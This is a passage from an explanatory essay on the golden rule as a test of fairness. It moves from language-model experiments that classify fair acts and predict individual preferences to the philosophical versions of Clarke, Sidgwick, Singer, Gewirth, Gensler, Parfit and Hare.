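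The researchers tested this on 100 unfair and 100 fair acts, with randomly generated people and verbs. ALBERT got 99 of the unfair acts right. Its one error was to predict that a girl would *always* like to be polluted. It got only 74 of the fair acts right, so its F1 score was 85.0 out of 100. This score combines the share of fair acts it identified with the share of its "fair" verdicts that were correct. The result for unfair acts is less impressive than it looks, because ALBERT generally tends to fill the blank with "not", and a program that always did so would have got all 100 right.

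An earlier method in the same paper compares whole sentences. A program converts each sentence into 512 numbers, so that sentences with similar uses get similar numbers. It then checks whether "the man hurt the child" is closer to "the child would wish it continue" or to "the child would wish it stop", and does the same with three other pairs of this kind. The method classified 78 of 100 fair sentences and 81 of 100 unfair ones correctly, for a reported F1 score of 78.0. A classification counted as correct if it matched the label already given to the sentence. One sentence labelled unfair is "The lady rejected the man", although most people would think she was entitled to reject him, even if he no doubt wishes she hadn't.

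The sentence-similarity method concerns the child, who is the recipient, while the ALBERT method concerns the man who did the killing, which is closer to the golden rule. This difference matters less in practice than it should, because neither method has any information about this particular man or child. Each has only the words "man" and "child" and how those words are used in a large collection of text.

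ALBERT's mistakes show how little its predictions have to do with anyone's wishes. It predicts that a dentist would always like to be remembered but a president would not, that a plumber would not like to be complimented, and that a student would not like to be promoted. Small changes of wording can also make its predictions wrong. It correctly predicts that a woman would "never" be happy being paid less than a man, but it also predicts that she would "never" be happy being paid.

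If the man who loves parties and the neighbour who dreads them both typed "the man threw the woman a surprise party" into the software, they would get the same answer. At best, then, the software measures what people typically want. Izzidien and colleagues are fairly open about this, saying that the text must represent typical human communication and not a fantasy world in which people enjoy being murdered. But measuring what people typically want is a different test from the one in their definition.

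Punishment is a harder case. Almost nobody wants to be arrested, so ALBERT predicts that a murderer would "never" wish to be arrested, and the method classes arresting murderers as unfair. The researchers fix this by asking whether the offender would accept having his own *offence* done to him. For an arrested hacker, ALBERT completes the sentence "A hacker is (blank) happy being hacked" with "never", at a probability of 0.44. The hacker would not accept being hacked, so he acted unfairly and can't complain about the arrest.

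This gets the right answer, but the new sentence tests whether hacking is fair and doesn't mention the arrest. If the police had shot the hacker, or a court had sent him to prison for sixty years, the sentence to complete would be the same and the answer would still be "never". Somebody also has to decide when to make the switch. "The police arrested the hacker" includes an offence to substitute, but "The police arrested the student", where a test of fairness would be most useful, does not. After the switch, "never" has to count in favour of the arrest, although it counted against it under the original method.

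### Following the majority

Suppose the software always correctly reported what most people would accept. If 90% of people would accept something, the software would be wrong about 10% of strangers, while evaluators who consult their own preferences would be wrong about 18% on average.

Individuals are poor at judging what the majority wants, as the 40 statements showed, but the average of many people's guesses can be very accurate. Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists, describes a study in which people guessed what other shoppers had bought. Individual guesses were often inaccurate, and people who hadn't bought detergent tended to think that others hadn't either. But the average guess correlated 0.95 with the truth, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A large collection of text might similarly average out individual quirks, although people write about some wishes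 far more than others.

The policies differ in who bears the errors, which the lower error rate doesn't show. The table divides recipients into the 90% who would accept the act and the 10% who would not, and shows how often each policy gets each group wrong. It does this for an evaluator who is a stranger (a correlation of 0) and for an old friend with fairly similar preferences (a correlation of 0.5).

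| | Stranger consults himself | Friend consults himself | Anyone follows the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient with the usual preference | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Recipient with the unusual preference | 90% | 45% | 100% |
| All recipients | 18% | 9% | 10% |

The majority policy is right about everyone with the usual preference and wrong about everyone else. Among strangers, this makes little difference to a recipient with an unusual preference. Nine strangers in ten would have misjudged her anyway by relying on their own preferences, so the policy adds only the errors of the tenth, who shares hers. The policy matters far more among friends. A friend who judges by his own preference is right about her more than half the time, but if he switches to the majority's preference, he will always be wrong about her. He would also make slightly more errors overall.

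Under the majority policy, errors about her preferences are also the same each time, whereas strangers' errors vary. If ten different strangers each plan something for her, she can expect one of them to get it right, but if all ten use the same software, they will all make the same mistake and she will have to correct each of them.

### Predicting one person at a time

The obvious improvement on using one's own preferences is to use those of people similar to the other person. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) examined how much judgments of fairness differ between groups. In the study, 1,000 online workers saw pairs of social media comments, often offensive, that were similar except that they mentioned different groups of people, such as men and women. The workers judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other. The odds of finding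 unequal treatment acceptable were 0.79 times as high for workers whose education ended with high school as for those with a bachelor's degree, and 0.81 times as high for political independents as for Democrats. Men and women did not differ significantly. The study doesn't measure how much people disagree about fairness in general, because it deliberately used pairs that people disagreed about.

The workers also guessed how the "average American" would answer. These guesses matched their own views 90% of the time among workers over 67 and 73% of the time among LGBTQ+ workers. The study didn't survey average Americans, so it can't show whose guesses were right. People who are often in a minority may have learned not to assume that others agree with them. If so, they would be better than most at noticing when the acceptance test is likely to fail.

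Knowing someone's group helped little in predicting these guesses. Lerner and colleagues trained small language models separately on the guesses of different groups, such as Democrats or people under 38. The models usually did no better on their own group than models trained on another group's answers, and most scored around 60% on a scale where chance is 50%. Giving each group's model an equal vote worked better than training one model on everybody. It significantly improved predictions for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and made none significantly worse. This is a sensible way to stop a large group from outweighing small ones, but it still produces one answer for everybody, including people who disagree with it.

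Newer language models can base their predictions on information about a particular person. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave a model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant and had it answer survey questions as that participant would. The model matched participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a fair comparison because nobody can be expected to predict a preference that changes within two weeks.

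Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, got much weaker results. They built a simulated "twin" of each participant from extensive earlier survey answers and tested the twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answer and the participant's answer averaged about 0.2. Personal data helped the twins capture how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a person's exact answer.

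A program's predictions can match people's answers often and still correlate weakly with them. If 90% of people answer a question the same way, a program can be right 90% of the time by always predicting that answer, without using any information about the individual. A recipient with unusual preferences needs a program that can detect that they are unusual, and correlation is the better measure of that ability. As a rough illustration, a program that predicted "yes" for 90% of people, but whose predictions had a correlation of only 0.2 with their real answers, would be wrong 14.4% of the time. That is a lower error rate than a stranger would have by consulting his own preferences, but a higher one than always predicting the majority answer. These models were from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

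*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) suggests using a language model to predict which treatment patients would choose when they can no longer say what they want. The model would be adapted to the patient's own record, which could include emails, social media posts and past medical decisions. An earlier version of the idea would have used age, sex and other general characteristics, and so would have made the same prediction for everyone who shared them, including patients with unusual preferences.

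A program that predicts preferences is easier to justify for unconscious patients than in ordinary life, where we can usually ask people what they want. The relatives who would otherwise answer for the patient are wrong about a third of the time, often in the direction of their own wishes, so a program could improve on them without being very accurate. But it would have to be shown to predict preferences about *treatment*, and a lifetime of emails may contain nothing about ventilators. It would also have to work for patients whose preferences differ from the majority's. The digital twins were less accurate for participants with lower incomes, less education or less moderate politics, so a good average score could hide much worse predictions for some patients.

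## Judging by a general standard instead of a particular liking

Someone who is bad at guessing what his neighbour wants can still ask whether he would accept having his own tastes ignored. The man who loves parties would be annoyed if his friends planned his birthday without considering what he enjoys. If he wouldn't accept that, then by the acceptance test it is unfair for him to ignore his neighbour's tastes. Since she hates parties, the party no longer passes the test, even though he has still consulted only his own preferences.

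The general-standard reading of the test requires people to treat others by the standard they want for themselves, but the particular treatment can differ. A host who likes broccoli needn't serve it to everyone, as long as he takes his guests' tastes as seriously as he would want them to take his.

### Clarke's rule and Sidgwick's restatement

In the early eighteenth century, the English philosopher Samuel Clarke proposed the Rule of Equity. If I judge it reasonable or unreasonable for someone else to do something for me, I thereby declare it reasonable or unreasonable for me to do the same for him "in the like case". In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick calls this the golden rule "precisely stated".

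Clarke's wording improves on the Gospels'. It refers to what I judge reasonable rather than what I want, so the easygoing man with the $100 debt can't keep the money just because he wouldn't miss it if he were the lender. "In the like case" also allows for differences in circumstance, such as a broken leg, as does Gensler's "in the same situation".

James Gould, in *Clarifying Singer's Golden Rule*, quotes Clarke as referring to whatever I "rightly" judge reasonable. Sidgwick's quotation lacks the word "rightly", which Gould takes to mean with sound reason and for the public good. Without it, the rich man who thinks that nobody owes the able-bodied poor anything passes Clarke's test. He fails if the word is included, but only by a standard that he can't find in his own judgment, as on Goodman's version.

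Sidgwick thinks the ordinary golden rule is imprecise, because a person might wish for someone else's "co-operation in sin" and be willing to reciprocate, like Goodman's drunkard. Replacing "wish" with "think right" doesn't fully solve the problem. People's natures and circumstances differ, so it can be wrong for A to treat B the way it is right for B to treat A. For example, a doctor may ask a patient how much she drinks, but she has no right to ask him the same question.

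Sidgwick therefore restates the principle negatively. If it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different people. Some difference in their natures or circumstances must give a reasonable ground for treating them differently. He considers this self-evident, but admits that it doesn't "give complete guidance". In practice, it puts the burden of proof on anyone who treats another person in a way he would complain about if it were done to him.

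Sidgwick's principle resolves only one of the two birthday cases. If the neighbour who dreads parties wants to throw one for the man who loves them, she has to justify it, because she would complain if he did the same for her. She easily can, because he will be thrilled, so the principle removes the false prohibition. But when the man plans a party for her, he has nothing to justify, because he would be delighted if she threw one for him. The false permission remains because the principle says only that a difference between people can excuse different treatment, not that it ever requires it.

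Suppose a man plans a party for a woman who doesn't like parties. He wouldn't complain if someone threw him a party, but he would complain if people ignored his tastes. To avoid judging the plan by his own tastes, he has to describe it in more general terms. If "ignoring her tastes" is the right description, the burden of proof falls on him.

### Singer's quarrelsome man

Marcus Singer (1963), in *The Golden Rule*, builds this change of description into the rule. He distinguishes a particular interpretation, on which I should do to others the specific things I would like them to do to me, from a general one, on which I should treat them by the same standards I would like them to apply to me. His example is a quarrelsome man who loves being provoked. The particular interpretation implies that he should provoke everyone he meets, but on the general one he should recognize that he wants others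 to have some regard for his wishes and have the same regard for theirs, which for most people means leaving them in peace.

In a passage that Gould quotes, Singer describes "taking account of and respecting, but not necessarily acceding to" what others want. A host can therefore consider a dinner guest's wish to keep the silver and still say no. But the party lover can use the same reasoning. He might think carefully about his neighbour's dread of parties, decide that she will get over it once the party starts, and send out the invitations. Whether he has respected her wishes depends on which wishes a respectful person ought to grant, and Singer's formula doesn't settle that.

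Singer would not be very troubled by this, because he regards the rule as a method for deriving more specific rules, not as a complete moral theory. Gould replies that even "method" is too strong a word. In his view, the rule encourages people to approach a problem in a good spirit, but it leaves "right" and "good" undefined, so they can't use it to work out what to do.

The general interpretation also assumes that everybody wants regard for their wishes. Many quarrelsome people don't, or say they don't. They speak their minds, expect others to do the same, and feel insulted when anyone tries to spare their feelings. A man like this can sincerely apply Singer's general interpretation and go on provoking people, because he wants others to be just as inconsiderate towards him. The problem of differing preferences therefore arises for general standards as well as for particular likings.

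Asking a more general question still helps, because people agree more about how they should be treated in general than about parties, and the test rarely goes wrong when nearly everyone would give the same answer. But the general question is also less informative. He learns that he should consider what his neighbour likes, but he still has to find out what that is, and people are poor at guessing what others like.

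### One dinner, four descriptions

An evaluator can describe the same act at several levels of generality, and the verdict may change with the level. Suppose a host is a committed vegetarian who loves broccoli. The guest hates broccoli and loves steak, but his doctor has told him to eat more vegetables and less red meat. The host would like others to consider both his tastes and his health when they cook for him.

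| How the host describes what he is doing | Serving broccoli | Serving steak |
|---|---|---|
| Serving this particular dish | Fair: he would enjoy it | Unfair: he would refuse it |
| Serving something the guest likes or dislikes | Unfair: he wouldn't accept food he dislikes | Fair: he would accept food he likes |
| Serving something good or bad for the guest | Fair: he would accept food that is good for him | Unfair: he wouldn't accept food that is bad for him |
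| Following a standard he endorses | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |

The verdict on the broccoli changes from fair to unfair and back to fair, although the food and both men's preferences stay the same. Every description is also true, because the host is serving broccoli, his guest dislikes it, and it would do the guest good.

At the most general level, the host probably endorses several standards. He thinks a guest should be able to enjoy his dinner, which counts against broccoli, and that nobody should serve meat, which counts against steak. A sensible host would make a mushroom risotto, but he would choose it by weighing his guest's pleasure against his own principles. He can't learn from the acceptance test how to do that, or even that these are the things to weigh.

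Describing an act more generally tends to produce agreement because it leaves out what people disagree about. The host and the guest disagree about broccoli but agree that food should be enjoyable. Nearly everyone can agree to follow a standard they endorse. But a host who believes that guests should eat what they are served can agree to this too, and he will still serve the broccoli.

For an ordinary dinner between friends, the second description seems best, since what matters is mainly whether the guest likes the food. A parent cooking for a six-year-old should probably give more weight to the third. People can tell this because they know something about friends and children, and they need that knowledge before they can choose which description to apply the test to.

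### Ishmael and the idol

Choosing a description is harder when two people disagree about religion, because each thinks the other is mistaken. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael describes what he wants from Queequeg as "joining in the other person's worship", so he decides that he must worship Queequeg's idol. If he had described it more concretely, as "joining in Presbyterian worship", he would have concluded that he should remain a Presbyterian. Izzidien and colleagues describe it more abstractly, as an invitation to the *correct* form of prayer, and conclude that Ishmael should invite Queequeg to Presbyterianism. They add that Ishmael wouldn't want anyone to take him away from the correct form of prayer, so he should stay a Presbyterian.

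That last step is odd because it starts from what Ishmael doesn't want others to do to him and ends with what he should do himself. The golden rule would normally end with how he should treat Queequeg, and that depends heavily on how the principle is worded. If the principle is "don't take people away from the correct form of prayer", Ishmael, who doesn't think idol worship is correct, may try to convert Queequeg. If it is "don't take people away from the form of prayer they *believe* is correct", he should leave Queequeg alone.

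Ishmael would accept being treated according to either principle. Choosing between them means deciding whether people should tolerate religious practices they think are mistaken, which is the question he needed help with. Izzidien and colleagues defend their answer by pointing out that Ishmael avoids contradicting himself, since he wishes everyone were Presbyterian. But he also wouldn't contradict himself if he wished that everyone would follow their own conscience.

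Izzidien and colleagues also use abstraction to answer other objections, including the objection that people who followed the golden rule would always do what others wanted and never get anything for themselves. They reply that nobody would want others to act to their own detriment for his sake, so the rule doesn't require him to do so for theirs. This is a sensible limit on self-sacrifice, though taken strictly it would excuse people from nearly all help that leaves the helper worse off, including help they would be very glad to receive.

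Another objection concerns two people who meet every week to tear out one of each other's fingernails. Each accepts it, so the act passes the test. The reply is that people have a dignity they can't suspend by agreement, and that torture violates it. Most people would probably agree that something is wrong with these meetings. But the reply relies on the principle "treat people with dignity" and on a particular view of what dignity requires. Neither participant would have reached that view by asking what he would accept.

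### Gewirth's generic rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to find a level of description that nobody could reasonably reject. He wanted to replace what people happen to desire with what every rational agent has to desire, and then to derive rights from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he first set out the argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). It goes roughly as follows:

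1. Everyone who acts wants to succeed, whatever they are trying to do.
2. Success generally requires freedom and well-being. Freedom is control over one's own behaviour through unforced choice. Well-being is the ability to act, and to maintain and develop one's capacity to achieve one's purposes.
3. So every agent must regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, and must claim a right to them.
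4. The reason for this claim is simply that the person is an agent with purposes.
5. Everyone else is an agent with purposes too, so each agent must accept that all the others have the same rights.

Gewirth calls these rights generic because they protect what agents need in general. His supreme moral principle is that people should respect the generic rights of others as well as their own. It deals well with some of the people who cause trouble for the golden rule, such as Kant's healthy rich man, who would happily forgo all help if that excused him from helping others. Gewirth's principle can still require him to help, because as an agent he must want his own well-being, and in some circumstances the right to well-being includes a right to other people's help.

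The third step is probably the weakest part of the argument. A person stranded alone on an island needs water for anything she might want to do, but it would be strange for her to claim a *right* to it, because there is nobody to claim it from. A right requires other people to do something or to hold back, and we need a rule to explain why they must. If I can't do without something, it is important to me, but that doesn't obviously mean anyone else owes it to me.

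It is also unclear how generally an agent should describe her needs. If a concert pianist needs quiet in the evenings, why should she claim a right to what all agents need, rather than to what she needs for her own purposes? If she claimed a right to quiet, the fifth step would give every pianist the same right, and her neighbour with the drum kit could make a similar argument for a right to make noise. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) addresses this question, which its abstract describes as relatively neglected, and argues that Gewirth's idea of prudence requires agents to identify with the role of a generic agent. This would solve the problem if it is right about prudence. But prudence usually means looking after one's own interests, which for the pianist include playing the piano.

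Even if every step works, generic rights are too general to settle many of the cases that prompted the objection. The flatmates who divided the chores both keep their freedom and well-being whichever of them cleans the bathroom. *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights and Moral Duties*, which defends Gewirth, accepts that his core argument can't address "enormously many" issues about rights and duties, but recommends it as a starting point for thinking about them.

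Gewirth's principle also ends up having little in common with the acceptance test. It forbids a man to push others around even if he would happily let them do the same to him, because they have rights regardless of what he would accept. This is a better verdict than the acceptance test gives, but it comes from a different theory.

### Where the standard comes from

Archbishop Richard Whately said that the golden rule presupposes a knowledge of justice, and gave the example of a landlord. If the landlord were the tenant, he would prefer to have the land for nothing. If he took the rule as a complete guide to right and wrong, he would have to stop charging rent. He can avoid this conclusion only if he already believes that a tenant owes rent.

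A modern textbook prints Whately's discussion under the title "A Critique of the Golden Rule", but *Whately and the Golden Rule* (2015) points out that its context matters, because one theme of Whately's book is that human beings have a moral faculty, which we call conscience. If that is true, the golden rule's reliance on a knowledge of justice is no great fault, because the people using it have that knowledge. The rule can still help them when self-interest tempts them to forget it. This is a good defence of the golden rule as advice, but it doesn't help the acceptance test as a definition, because a definition of fairness can't depend on the landlord already knowing what is fair.

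Gould is less confident about where people get their standards. He thinks most people take their ideas of right and good from their own society but believe they got them from the golden rule. He describes a city in the American South where one Christian church held that racial segregation was ethical, another that it was unethical, and a third that it was neither.

The host's dinner helps explain the churches' disagreement. A white churchgoer might describe segregation as each race worshipping in its own church, and sincerely say he would accept that, since he already worships in his own church. He would be much less likely to accept being turned away from a church door because of his colour. Here the more general description is worse, because it leaves out what segregation does to the people it excludes.

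The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy views custom more favorably, suggesting that social conventions about reciprocity may guide people better than their own attempts at empathy, and that the golden rule can help them judge whether a convention is legitimate. Both suggestions are plausible for conventions such as returning a borrowed car with a full tank. But a person who takes his standards from a convention of segregation will have trouble using the rule to see what is wrong with it.

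Another possible source of a general standard is human nature. Philosophy Now's *The Golden Rule Redux* argues that the rule is from a certain point of view "devoid of content", because it leaves open what people would have others do to them. It suggests that one way to save the rule is to assume that human beings have a certain nature. This is close to natural law, a tradition which holds that people can discover through reason what is good for human beings. Duxbury criticises both Singer's and Gewirth's versions of the golden rule and prefers a natural-law version.

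On a natural-law version of the golden rule, some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whatever they want. Under the rule, people may not arbitrarily favour themselves where these goods are concerned. A man who doesn't care about his own health still may not damage his neighbour's, because her health is good for her however he feels about his own. Goodman's drunkard can't justify leading others into drink by saying he would welcome the same treatment, because drunkenness harms him too.

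This gives the rule much more content than Singer's version has, but the content comes from the list of goods, and anyone who rejects the list will need a separate argument for it. The list also gives little help with the neighbour's birthday. It presumably includes friendship and perhaps peace of mind, but thirty guests would provide plenty of friendship while ruining her peace of mind. One would have to know what she is like to tell which matters more to her.

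So an evaluator who describes an act concretely imposes his own tastes on other people, while one who describes it abstractly enough to avoid this needs a standard from somewhere else, whether from conscience, custom, the needs of agents or human nature. This dilemma is less severe at intermediate levels of abstraction. "Consider what she likes" isn't tied to anyone's particular tastes, almost everyone would want others to follow it, and it is enough to stop a host from serving broccoli to a guest he has heard complain about it. But it isn't enough to deal with greedy guests or landlords, or with the question of whom to convert.

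### What consistency still rules out

Defenders of the general-standard reading can reply that a requirement can be useful without settling everything. Consistency alone rules out some behaviour. Suppose a man always chooses the film he and his wife watch, and sulks when she chooses one without asking him. Sidgwick's principle requires him to point to a difference between them, and "because it's me" doesn't count. He might say that he has had a hard week at work, but then she gets to choose whenever her week has been harder. She can use any reason he gives, which makes it difficult for him to go on choosing every film.

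Consistency rules out only a combination of attitudes. The husband can't ignore his wife's tastes *and* think it wrong of her to ignore his. He could become consistent by giving up either attitude. If he sincerely stopped minding what they watched, he could ignore her tastes with a clear conscience. Most people do mind, so the requirement has some force, but it has the least force against people who are hard to bother.

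*Towards an Adequate Theory of Universalizability* (Ring, 1993) explains that Kant's example of a false promise avoids this weakness. A man in financial trouble wants to borrow money by promising to repay it, although he knows he can't. If everyone in trouble made such promises, nobody would believe them, and his promise wouldn't get him the money. He can't consistently want everyone to act as he does, because his plan works only if other people are generally honest. How he would feel about being deceived makes no difference. Even the easygoing debtor, who wouldn't mind if a friend never repaid him, would need the lender to believe his promise.

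The philosopher David Wiggins objects that a purely formal test like this has no content until someone adds facts about the world. The false promise example does rely on the fact that people stop trusting promises that are usually broken. Ring, following Onora Nell's interpretation of Kant, replies that the test can include enough such facts to have substance and still be formal. This seems right about the borrower, since knowing that lenders learn from experience doesn't require a theory of justice.

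But the borrower can try to escape by describing his plan more narrowly. If only left-handed men borrowing on a Tuesday made false promises, trust would survive and his plan would work. Being left-handed obviously has nothing to do with whether someone may lie. Sidgwick's version accounts for this by requiring a *reasonable* ground for different treatment. Most people can recognise such a clearly unreasonable ground, but they can't do it by consistency alone.

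A sufficiently determined person can also hold terrible views consistently. Izzidien and colleagues discuss the philosopher Richard Rorty's example of a Nazi so committed that he would favour his own elimination if he turned out to be Jewish. They reply that discovering he was Jewish would change the premises on which he had built his identity as a Nazi, so nobody can assume that he would keep his views. That is probably true of most Nazis, but Rorty's example is of one who would keep his views, and consistency gives him no reason to change them.

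Ring thinks consistency is most useful for a narrow part of morality that includes promises. She accepts that it won't resolve hard dilemmas, and concludes that much of the rest of ethics has no right or wrong answers, only better and worse ways of reaching an answer. That may be true of dinners, but it is less convincing in the case of the man who gave his flatmate the bathroom to clean. He is consistent, since he would clean it himself without complaint, and he hasn't lied to her or broken a promise. Yet she has a reasonable objection to the rota, and he won't understand it until he knows how much worse the job is for her than it would be for him.

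## Imagining oneself in the other's place with the other's preferences

Full role reversal means imagining oneself in the recipient's circumstances and with the recipient's preferences. If the man who gave his flatmate the bathroom to clean only imagines doing the job himself, he will find that he doesn't mind, because he isn't easily disgusted. He will learn more if he also imagines finding it as revolting as she does.

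Once the man who wants to throw his neighbour a surprise party has imagined himself in the neighbour's place, with the neighbour's preferences, it still isn't obvious what he should ask himself. The table uses his case to separate three questions that people often confuse.

| Question | His answer |
|---|---|
| Would I want the party if I had her circumstances and my own tastes? | Yes |
| Would I want the party if I had her circumstances and her tastes? | No |
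| Do I now accept that somebody throws me the party in a case where I have her circumstances and her tastes? | Probably not, but it is up to him |

If he keeps his own tastes, he is applying the ordinary acceptance test, with an allowance for things like broken legs. If he takes on all her tastes, he would want whatever she wants, so asking what he would want amounts to asking what she wants. The last question is about his attitude today, as a man who loves parties, to a case in which he would dread them. He will probably say no, but the question itself doesn't make that answer necessary. Gensler's and Hare's versions of role reversal disagree mainly about whether anything else does.

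### Changing persons and characters

Adam Smith describes full role reversal in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), while arguing that sympathy isn't selfish. He is answering some philosophers who thought that if I feel for you by imagining your misfortune happening to me, I must be feeling sorry for myself. When Smith condoles with a man who has lost his only son, he considers what he would suffer if he really were that man, not what he would suffer, with his own character and profession, if he had a son who died: "I not only change circumstances with you, but I change persons and characters." His grief is therefore entirely on the father's account. Smith adds that a man can sympathise with a woman in childbirth, although he can't imagine suffering her pains as the man he is.

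Smith is explaining a feeling here, not proposing a test of fairness, but the distinction applies to such a test too. A man who never wanted children would badly underestimate the father's loss if he asked how much he himself would miss a son.

Elsewhere in the book, Smith describes a kind of sympathy in which the observer keeps part of his own character. We pity a man who has lost his reason, even if he laughs and sings and doesn't know anything is wrong. We can't be sharing his feelings, because he is cheerful. Smith thinks we consider what we would feel in his condition if we could also look at it with our present reason and judgment, though he admits that this may be impossible. Someone who took on the man's character completely would feel as cheerful as he does and see nothing to pity.

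### Gensler's demand for consistency

Under Gensler's rule, people should treat others only as they consent to being treated in the same situation. *Understanding the Golden Rule*, a course adapted from one of his books, specifies that the situation includes the other person's likes and dislikes. Flores, in *The Not So Golden Rule*, points out that the rule concerns a person's *present* attitude to an imagined case, and that it forbids the combination of doing something to another person and being unwilling for anyone to do it to oneself in the same situation.

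The host who loves broccoli would apply the rule like this:

1. He finds out how the dinner would affect his guest. She can't stand broccoli, and will have to force it down or leave it on the plate in front of him.
2. He imagines being the guest, with her dislike of broccoli as well as her seat at the table.
3. He asks whether he is *now* willing for a host to serve him broccoli in that case.
4. If he isn't willing, he can't consistently serve it to her.

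Like the husband who always chose the film, he can become consistent by changing either what he does or what he minds.

Gensler's rule improves on the principles that ask only for a general standard. Sidgwick's principle allowed the neighbour who dreads parties to throw one for the man who loves them, but it didn't stop him from throwing one for her. Under Gensler's rule, she imagines loving parties and is willing for someone to give her one in that case, so she may go ahead. He imagines dreading parties, and if he is like most people he will object to the thirty guests. The rule removes both the false prohibition on her throwing a party and the false permission for him to throw one, and he doesn't have to redescribe his plan in more general terms.

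The reference to a present attitude is meant for cases where a person's wishes shouldn't decide the matter, such as when a criminal asks a judge to let him go. If the judge asks what she would want as a criminal, the answer is her freedom. But she can also ask whether she is now willing for a judge to send her to prison if she had committed his crime. Flores explains that she can say yes, because she knows she would be a danger to others. Similarly, a host whose guest would like to keep the silver can imagine coveting it himself and find that he is perfectly willing for a host to stop him.

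But the man who loves parties can use the same reasoning. "If I ever turned into someone who dreaded parties," he may say, "I'd want my friends to throw me one and snap me out of it." If he is sincere, he is consistent, and the rule again wrongly permits him to throw the party. Like the judge, he imagines having a preference and then declines to go along with it. Most people would say that the judge is right and he is wrong, because a criminal's wish to be free shouldn't decide his sentence, but a woman's dread of parties should decide whether she gets one. But they already know this about sentences and parties, and couldn't derive it from Gensler's rule.

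Gensler can accept this more easily than someone who wants a definition of fairness, because his rule is only a necessary condition and he has separate requirements for ruling out flawed desires. The course describes the rule as a test of consistency that "isn't an infallible guide" to right and wrong. *The golden rule of ethics* classifies his approach as a "formal" interpretation of the golden rule and argues that it is compatible with a "material" one based on what people rationally desire.

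The philosopher Derek Parfit's version requires a more limited change of character. It allows us to treat people only in ways that we could rationally accept if we were about to take their places and "would be relevantly like them". Philosophy Now describes his example of a racist hotel owner who turns black people away. The owner has to imagine being black when most hotels exclude black people, or being white when black people own most of the hotels and exclude whites. Imagining one hotel refusing him a room isn't enough, because that would only be a nuisance. Philosophy Now adds the example of a doctor who would want to hear the full truth if he had a fatal illness. His patient may lack both the strength and the family support to bear it, and the doctor has to imagine lacking them too.

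Because of the word "relevantly", the evaluator doesn't have to imagine every detail of another person's life, but he does have to decide which details are relevant. The doctor obviously needs to imagine having no family, but it is less clear whether the host should imagine having his guest's greed.

### Hare's argument and the bicycle

The Oxford philosopher Hare tried to show that anyone who makes moral judgements at all has to give other people's preferences the same weight as his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he disliked giving and receiving presents because he thought the recipient knows best what he wants.

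An early form of the argument, in Hare's *Freedom and Reason* (1963), concerns a man who wants to imprison his debtor, as the law allows, but who also owes money to somebody else. If he simply decides to do it, there may be nothing to say to him. But if he says that he *ought* to do it, he commits himself to a principle under which his own creditor should imprison him, and he is unlikely to want that. Hare thinks the argument still has force against a creditor who has no debts, because the principle also covers the imaginary case in which he is the debtor.

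In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he developed this into a general argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Moral judgements are *universalizable*. If I judge that I ought to do something to you, I must make the same judgement about any case that is exactly similar except for who is in which position. This includes the case in which I am in your position with your preferences.
2. Moral judgements are *prescriptive*. If I sincerely judge that someone ought to do something, I want them to do it.
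3. If I fully know what I would prefer in your position with your preferences, I now have an equally strong preference about what should happen to me in that case.
4. So a conflict between your preferences and mine becomes a conflict between preferences that are all mine, and I should settle it as I settle my other conflicts, by weighing them.

The conclusion is preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, taking account of how strong they are.

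Hare's example is a driver who can park his car only by moving someone else's bicycle. The cyclist has a mild aversion to this. Hare gives no figures, but suppose that the driver's preference for moving the bicycle has a strength of 4 and the cyclist's preference against it has a strength of 1. (Measuring two people's preferences on one scale is a large assumption, which matters more when many people are involved.)

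The driver starts with a preference of +4 for moving the bicycle in the actual case. When he imagines being the cyclist, with her aversion to having it moved, he acquires a preference of −1 about the imagined case. A moral judgement has to be the same for both cases, so he tries extending his +4 to the imagined case, where it outweighs the −1. He can therefore judge that he ought to move the bicycle. If the cyclist had a bad back and would have to carry the bicycle home from wherever the driver left it, her preference might be −6. That would outweigh his +4 in both cases, so he ought to leave the bicycle alone and look for another space.

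Hare compares this to a driver whose *own* bicycle is in the way. He would find it moderately inconvenient to move it and highly inconvenient not to park, so he would readily move it. The comparison makes the method seem natural, but it isn't exact. Someone who owns both the car and the bicycle has two conflicting preferences about the same situation. When the bicycle is someone else's, the driver has one preference about the actual situation and another about an imaginary one. He can satisfy the first without frustrating the second, because the imaginary situation isn't happening. In *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Rabinowicz (2009) calls this the No-Conflict Problem.

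Requiring the same judgement for both cases creates a conflict, which is why the bicycle example works. But the method fails when a third person is involved. If the driver has a preference of +4 and two cyclists have preferences of −3 and −2, he weighs his preference against each of theirs in a separate imagined case. His is stronger each time, although their combined −5 outweighs it.

With the philosopher Bertil Strömberg, Rabinowicz proposed a different way to reach a single judgement. The driver should look for one preference, *x*, that he could hold about every case while changing his existing preferences as little as possible. In the first bicycle example those preferences are +4 and −1. If he measures the change by adding up the squared differences, he has to minimise

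(*x* − 4)² + (*x* + 1)².

This is smallest when *x* is 1.5, the average of the two. The average is positive, so he ought to move the bicycle. The method gives the average for any number of people, which is the result a preference utilitarian wants.

The driver could instead measure change by adding up the sizes of the differences. The total is then 5 for every *x* from −1 to 4, so he could end up for moving the bicycle, against it or indifferent. Squaring gives extra weight to large differences, which seems to reflect a concern that nobody's preference should suffer too much. Rabinowicz points out that utilitarians don't normally care about this kind of fairness, and says he wishes he knew why they need it here to reach their own conclusion.

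### Whether knowing a preference means sharing it

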